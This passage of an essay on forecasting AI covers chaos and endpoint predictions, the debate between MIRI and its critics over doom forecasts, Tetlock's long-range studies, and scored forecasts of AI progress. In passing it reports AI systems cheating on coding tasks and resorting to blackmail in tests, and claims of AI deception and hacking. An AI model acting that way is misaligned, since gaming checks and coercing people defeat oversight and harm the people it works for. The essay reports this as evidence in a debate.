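This is a sound example of an endpoint that is easy to predict, but it doesn't excuse anyone from making interim forecasts. The rule that makes the atom's decay within an hour so certain also gives a 50% chance of decay in the first minute, 75% in the first two and 99.9% in the first ten. With a million such atoms, about half a million will be left after one minute, give or take several hundred. Physicists trust the rule because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay this way. If somebody predicted that the atom would be gone in an hour but refused to predict how many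 of a million similar atoms would be left after one minute, we would have no reason to believe them.

The commenter also asked why Barnett did not accept MIRI's favourite example, a game of chess against the program Stockfish. A human player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can be sure of losing. Chaos doesn't prevent this second prediction, because Stockfish responds to whatever the human does, so many different games end the same way.

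Yet people know this mainly from earlier games. Chess ratings turn a record of results into odds, by a formula in which a player with a lead of D points can expect to win a share of the available points equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

or 91% with a lead of 400 and 99% with a lead of 800. The result also depends on how the game starts. Strong human players can beat Stockfish if it begins without its queen, though a different program, built to play without one, still wins most such games against them. Even in chess, then, "the cleverer side wins" is a safe forecast only for someone who knows how large the advantage is and what each side starts with.

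Barnett objected that the comparison is too vague to interpret without assumptions about what AGI will be like. He asked why all humanity should count as one player and all AI systems as the other, in a game that only one side can win. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning means getting more resources than people have or killing everyone.

He also accepted an example from chemistry, that chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction more easily than the short-lived substances that form on the way. He thought they could do this because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect the reaction to settle into a particular state. He had not yet seen a compelling reason to expect AGI to settle into a particular state however people develop it.

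An endpoint is predictable when there is a known reason why most paths lead to it, such as that decay cannot be undone or that Stockfish corrects for its opponent's moves. Without such a reason, an unpredictable path is no evidence about the end. In the example of the pendulum that swings over three magnets, friction guarantees that the pendulum will stop, so a forecaster can be certain that it will be at rest in an hour. But the outcome also includes which magnet it stops near, and the forecaster can give each magnet only a one in three chance. Similarly, somebody might be right that people will eventually build a superintelligence and have no idea whether it will be friendly.

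Another commenter defended endpoint forecasts with the history of flight. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and guessed that people would too, long before anyone could describe a working aircraft. The commenter argued that superintelligence is similar, since human intelligence exists and nothing suggests that it is the maximum. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but pointed out that this is a long way from an 80% chance of doom. Leonardo's guess also had no deadline, so nobody could have scored it as wrong before it came true about four centuries later.

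### Do the interim forecasts exist?

Yudkowsky's view implies more about the path than the slogan suggests. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he described it as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. The economy might keep growing by about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. Christiano expected the economy to speed up visibly first. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. If the economy grew that fast while people were still alive and in charge, it would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view.

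Until something of the kind happens, both would forecast the next few years largely by extending current trends, so their scores would be about the same. In the same discussion of MIRI's plan, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that a theory can only be unfalsifiable relative to another theory that makes the same predictions, and that the other theory is then just as untestable. A critic in that position should say that they find doom unlikely for other reasons, and should not treat the lack of a test as evidence against it.

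This is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't justify great confidence on either side. A reader objected that "the sky is green" and "the sky is not green" can each be wrong, but "the sky is green or not green" cannot, whatever one compares it with. If two theories agree about everything up to the end, nothing that happens before then can support either of them. Estimates of 80% and 20% must then both rest entirely on the theoretical argument.

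Alex Turner, the AI researcher who worries about self-fulfilling predictions, made a related argument from Bayes' theorem. People at MIRI seemed to have grown more confident in their theory over the years. If recent AI systems made them more confident, they must have seen something that was more likely if the theory was true, and not seeing it should have made them less confident. Suppose some behaviour has an 80% chance of appearing if disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% should rise to 80% on seeing it and fall to 20% if it fails to appear. That person has a testable prediction, even if they haven't written it down. A researcher at an AI lab replied that people can also learn by reasoning alone, as mathematicians do. Turner accepted this, so his argument applies only to confidence that comes from observing AI.

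Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, says that MIRI's core predictions about AI at its current level are coming true, including deception and hacking. This may well be right, but it is hard to score without the odds and dates that MIRI gave in advance. Someone who gave these behaviours a 95% chance by 2025 deserves more credit than someone who only said that they might occur at some point. A critic whom Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes and disputes complains that attempts to arrange bets with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares mostly failed. Yudkowsky and Christiano did eventually bet on how soon AI would meet a mathematics olympiad challenge, but the critic considered this only weakly related to the risk.

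Other people with similar views have been more specific. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's opinions unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his views resembled MIRI's but were less extreme. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives the opinion of a single contributor, names 2028 as the most likely year for people to lose control of the Earth. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent someone who expects an outcome close to Yudkowsky's from making predictions that others can check.

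### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which separates easy predictions from hard ones. Predicting that somebody will eventually build something the laws of physics allow is easier than predicting when. They think the goals of an advanced AI would be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

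Holding both claims requires a reason to think that nearly all the unpredictable goals would be bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one by comparing AI training with evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but left them with a taste for ice cream. If training is equally indirect, an AI might end up with any of a vast number of goals, few of which leave room for people. This is the right kind of argument for predicting an endpoint, but whether it is correct depends on how training works.

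Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that training an AI is unlike evolution. Evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They think this is closer to how people learn, and that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. They founded Mechanize, whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

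The book's online supplement addresses the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct its faults. It compares AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however long that takes. This forecast has the same form as the chess example, but there are no earlier cases to base it on. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons mature, and that developers made language models more controllable over successive versions by finding and fixing problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such fixes work only while the AI is too weak to resist them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the fixes will keep working as AI gets stronger, and the record so far cannot settle that by itself.

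Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of misbehaviour in existing systems, such as cheating on coding tasks and resorting to blackmail in tests, and say these look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is typical human behaviour and so fits a theory of human drives better. Both sides are explaining the list after the fact. They could learn more if each side wrote down, before the next generation of models appears, how often it expects those models to behave in ways no human would.

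### What chaos does excuse

People who refuse to give any odds because nobody can know are right that chaos can rule out confident forecasts, but they can still give the base rate. For example, the logistic map has a 20.5% chance of being above 0.9 at a given distant step.

For many questions about AI, nobody knows the base rate, and a forecaster may prefer to give a range such as 5% to 40%. Others can still check this roughly, because if the forecaster gives that range for many questions, the answer should be yes for 5% to 40% of them. A range from 0% to 100% excludes nothing, so people who give it have made no forecast. That is a respectable choice, but it leaves them no grounds for calling somebody else's forecast of 10% too high.

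Chaos also justifies less confident forecasts. In a field where chance events affect outcomes, a forecaster who says 60% where others say 95% may understand the field better than they do. So may a forecaster who gives a range of several decades for the date of AGI.

If the Millennium Prize question resolves as yes, that will not by itself show that the experts who gave it about 20% are bad forecasters. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or careless, and that when careless forecasters say 20%, the event happens half the time. If one event the forecaster put at 20% happens, your probability that the forecaster is well calibrated should fall from 50% to 29%. If five out of ten unrelated events put at 20% happen, it should fall from 50% to about 10%.

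### Fair terms

For a forecast to be scored fairly, the forecaster has to write down the odds, the deadline and how the question will be settled before anyone knows the answer. The forecaster also writes down any condition the forecast depends on, such as no international pause on AI development, and the question is void if that condition fails.

Setting several deadlines can make scoring fairer to a forecaster whose timing is only slightly off. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027, 85% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2030. If it arrives in the middle of 2028, the three forecasts score an average of 0.17, where lower is better. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, they score 0.71. The forecaster gets credit for being nearly right about the timing, without having to argue for it afterwards. Setting several pass marks on the same test can likewise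 give the forecaster credit when a model falls just short of one of them.

Forecasters need to answer many questions that are as unrelated as possible. If events that a forecaster puts at 90% really happen 75% of the time, there is still a 24% chance that at least nine out of ten will happen, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated. With 50 independent questions, the chance of at least 90% of them happening is below 1%. People who predict only an endpoint can take part by giving odds on early events that are more likely if they are right than if their critics are. If neither side can find such events, both should admit that their confidence comes from theory.

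Scores also need a benchmark, since some questions are easier than others. The usual comparison is with someone who knows only the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score)/(benchmark's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 means the forecasts did no better than the benchmark. The forecaster who said 90% on ten events and saw five of them happen has a skill of 1 − 0.41/0.25, or −0.64. Old frequencies quickly go out of date in AI, so simply extending recent trends may be a tougher and fairer benchmark than the historical base rate.

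This benchmark also lets us test the excuse. If AI is so chaotic that nobody can know anything about it two years ahead, nobody should consistently beat the benchmark on questions that far ahead. Forecasters who believe this can give the benchmark's odds and expect to do as well as anyone. If others keep beating them over many questions, AI is more predictable than they thought. Lorenz said he would accept this kind of demonstration for the weather.

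## What scored forecasts show

Philip Tetlock calls people "radical skeptics" if they think nobody can forecast world affairs. As Tetlock and colleagues describe this view, tiny changes that nobody can detect in time can alter the course of history, and a forecaster with a good long-range record has just been lucky. Meliorists think that some things are predictable to a measurable degree and that some people predict them better than others. They accept that accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead, and that a shock can ruin even the best forecast.

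### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Skeptics often cite Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to rate the chances of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. According to the book, their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-third chance, and they did no better inside their own field than outside it.

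The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and the foxes beat the hedgehogs in both calibration and resolution. But the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Reviewers often took the book to show that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimps, but Tetlock and colleagues say it did not show that.

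The book's main questions concerned the next one, three or five years. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. The book had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile, though people often cite it as evidence that they are.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions, and the last of the 25-year ones could be scored in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked about the spread of nuclear weapons, covering 21 possible nuclear powers each time (mostly countries, plus terrorist groups). A country counted as a nuclear power once it had openly declared that it had the bomb and had carried out at least one test. India and Pakistan met both conditions in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. In 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or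 a region would break away.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Growth in error per year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts forecast more accurately than non-experts on questions about nuclear weapons. Non-experts did slightly better on questions about borders, but that difference could easily be chance. Error also grew 2.5 times faster on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

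Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a benchmark that gave every country the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts scored about 0.05 and the benchmark about 0.105 (lower scores are better), a skill of roughly 0.5 for the experts. On borders over the same period, forecasters scored about 0.15 against the benchmark's 0.174, a skill of only 0.14.

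When the nuclear experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their score did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

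The experts kept their advantage when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the countries that did go nuclear, and also when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. So the advantage did not depend on countries that any newspaper reader could rule out, such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts had firmer science to work with, since the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession.

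Tetlock and colleagues list the study's serious weaknesses at length. The groups were small, with only 13 people in the first round, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who believed 4% had to say zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The nuclear result is evidence against the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but it is consistent with the claim that people can seldom do it.

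Tetlock and colleagues want both sides to state beforehand how large an advantage they expect experts to have, so that neither can explain away results it dislikes. In their example, skeptics expect an advantage of zero standard deviations, give or take 0.1, and meliorists expect 0.20, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.40. If both expectations follow a bell curve and the measurement is exact, this result is about 800 times as likely on the meliorists' view. The border result, a disadvantage of 0.08, is about six times as likely on the skeptics' view. Nobody committed to these expectations in advance, and the actual measurements are noisy, so the figures only illustrate the method.

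### Would the experts have won in another history?

Because a believer in the butterfly effect can object that these scores come from a single run of history, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts for histories that might have happened. Looking back with colleagues, they judged only one alternative on the nuclear questions, Iran having the bomb by 2022, to be even moderately plausible. In that case, the experts' advantage would have risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired it, everybody's scores would have been much worse, but the experts would still have been ahead by 0.36. On the border questions, the two groups were about level, and would have remained so if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had become independent.

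The use of a nuclear weapon in combat would have reversed the result on another question. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that this would happen within 10 years and an 11% chance within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. It didn't happen, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If it had happened before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

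The objection from chance is therefore somewhat persuasive for rare disasters but weak for the spread of nuclear weapons, where the experts kept their advantage even when the assumed history was changed substantially. No such exercise can cover every possible history, and the people who judged which histories were plausible already knew what had happened.

### The 2022 tournament

Nuclear status changes slowly and AI does not, so the 25-year study cannot settle whether people can forecast AI. The records for AI are much shorter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI then achieved:

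| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All of these results were better than most participants expected. Across all resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or slow trends that carried on. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median did slightly better than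 "nothing will change", though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the turn of 2025, a survey by the website AI Digest asked people where AI would stand at the end of the year. The 421 respondents mostly came through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

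| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
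| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Someone who predicted no change would have been further off on every line except the last. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Many gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of these ranges did. They did worst on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

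The forecasters did less well on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to tell much about the forecasters' skill.

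The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was much more specific. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published in February by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, something due 12 months after publication would take about 18. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. It also described one company as three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the self-assessment estimated the real lead at two months at most.

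The 65% is an average across categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The graders preferred the category average because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of what AI can do.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions for longer. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without odds for each prediction, because it would be impressive if most were long shots and poor if most were near-certain.

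### Prize problems and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel should eventually give a better record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Its co-authors include Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan, who objects to governments relying on estimates of extinction risk. Most of the panel's questions are still open, though events have already cast doubt on a few forecasts.

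In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. One specialist thought that the new results current AI could find "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". About a year later, OpenAI released its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof and, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

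The 10% is hard to defend on either reading of the question. Under the prize's two-year rule, it should have been close to zero. If the experts ignored the rules and considered only the mathematics, the event they gave 10% happened more than a year before the deadline, and their forecast scores 0.81. The 20% forecast for 2030 is still unresolved, and it may have been low partly because some panelists expected the prize committee to be slow.

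The panel also forecast a measure from the research organization METR, the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. Length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, only 18 minutes less than the experts' median forecast for a date almost eight months away.

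But a fast-growing quantity can also fall short of a bold extrapolation. In a typical version of the AI Futures Project's original model that matches the speed of progress in *AI 2027*, the same measure reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. It would have to double about every six weeks from the May figure to get there. The two forecasts for the same date differ by a factor of 35.

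### When would AI forecast as well as people?

Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI will match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, cites the statistician Nate Silver, who said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two. On the institute's test, ForecastBench, the model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Longterm Wiki reports that, on a straight line through past scores, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

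In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level on this test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The straight-line forecast was about four months late, and Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

Extrapolating from a different measure of AI forecasting ability would have given a very different result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far a team of AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the four quarters from the summer of 2024, the gap was 11, 9, 18 and 20 points per question. A straight line through these figures implies a gap of more than 30 points by the summer of 2026, but the actual gap was 0.26, too small to distinguish from zero. The questions change each season, so the series is noisy. Extrapolation worked on one measure and failed badly on the other, and in mid-2025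 it would have been hard to know which to trust.

### What the errors look like

Even when small accidents decide each outcome, about one in five of the events that well-calibrated forecasters put at 20% will happen, and about half of all measured quantities will exceed their median forecasts. The butterfly effect makes individual forecasts miss, but it doesn't explain why they would keep missing in the same direction. If they do, the forecasters are probably making a mistake they could correct.

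The survey for 2025 looks much like honest scatter. Five of the seven outcomes came in above the median forecast, two of them only just, and a fair coin gives at least five heads in seven throws 23% of the time. The 2022 tournament looks different, since all four of the AI results that the institute highlights were on the high side. If the superforecasters' odds had been right and the results independent, the chance of all four would have been

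0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. For the experts it would have been one in 500.

However, the four results were not independent. They all depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so the forecasters may have been surprised once, not four times. A single unexpected development can make every forecast wrong in the same direction, even if the odds were reasonable when people gave them. In a small example from the survey, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Forecasts made before the announcement were around 30% below the final result, and those made after it were around 10% too high.

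This objection weakens the calculation a great deal, but not completely. However closely the four results were linked, the chance of all four cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. On the most forgiving assumption, then, the experts had fairly ordinary bad luck, while the superforecasters had given odds of about one in 43 to what happened. (The assumption may still be too harsh on them, because the institute naturally drew attention to the results that had surprised people.)

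Later forecasts are a better test than further calculations about the earlier ones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own figures from March 2025, which critics had dismissed as hype, were also too low.

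The superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. When the institute asked again nine months later, the average rating had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Forecasters who revise upwards once are just learning, but if they can tell that they will do so again next year, they should raise their forecasts now. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they had been too slow to learn.

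The records suggest that superforecasters tended to underestimate AI progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green energy, so a general distrust of technology doesn't explain this tendency. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Chance doesn't explain the underestimates of AI well either, because AI kept improving for years and some people with the same information expected it to.

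It is less clear how much forecasters should correct for the lean toward low forecasts. The AI records all come from the same few years, when much the same causes were at work, so they provide far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Respondents to the 2025 survey, who already expected fast progress, predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, and for most of its first year *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to raise their estimates will overestimate it.

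### From short-range success to distant risks

The track records of the best short-range forecasters do not settle the argument about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the wider world.

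The 25-year study had a similar problem. The nuclear experts had earned some trust by 2022, but their longer-range forecasts of nuclear war were almost the same as the other forecasters'. The experts gave a 29% chance of one within 50 years of 1997 and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. Knowing which group is more accurate therefore makes little difference to the estimate.

A good record on ordinary questions is also little evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, because few of them happen during the test. Tetlock and colleagues observe that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the risk was tiny.

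The Brier score makes this worse because it hardly penalizes extreme confidence about rare events. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, though the second probability was a hundred times smaller. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, in which a forecaster who gave an event probability f receives a penalty of −ln(f) if it happens. The two forecasters would then score 4.6 and 9.2. This gives people a reason not to dismiss disasters too lightly, but the penalty still applies only once the event happens.

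The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, superforecasters will get a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6, and experts will get 0.83 and 2.4.
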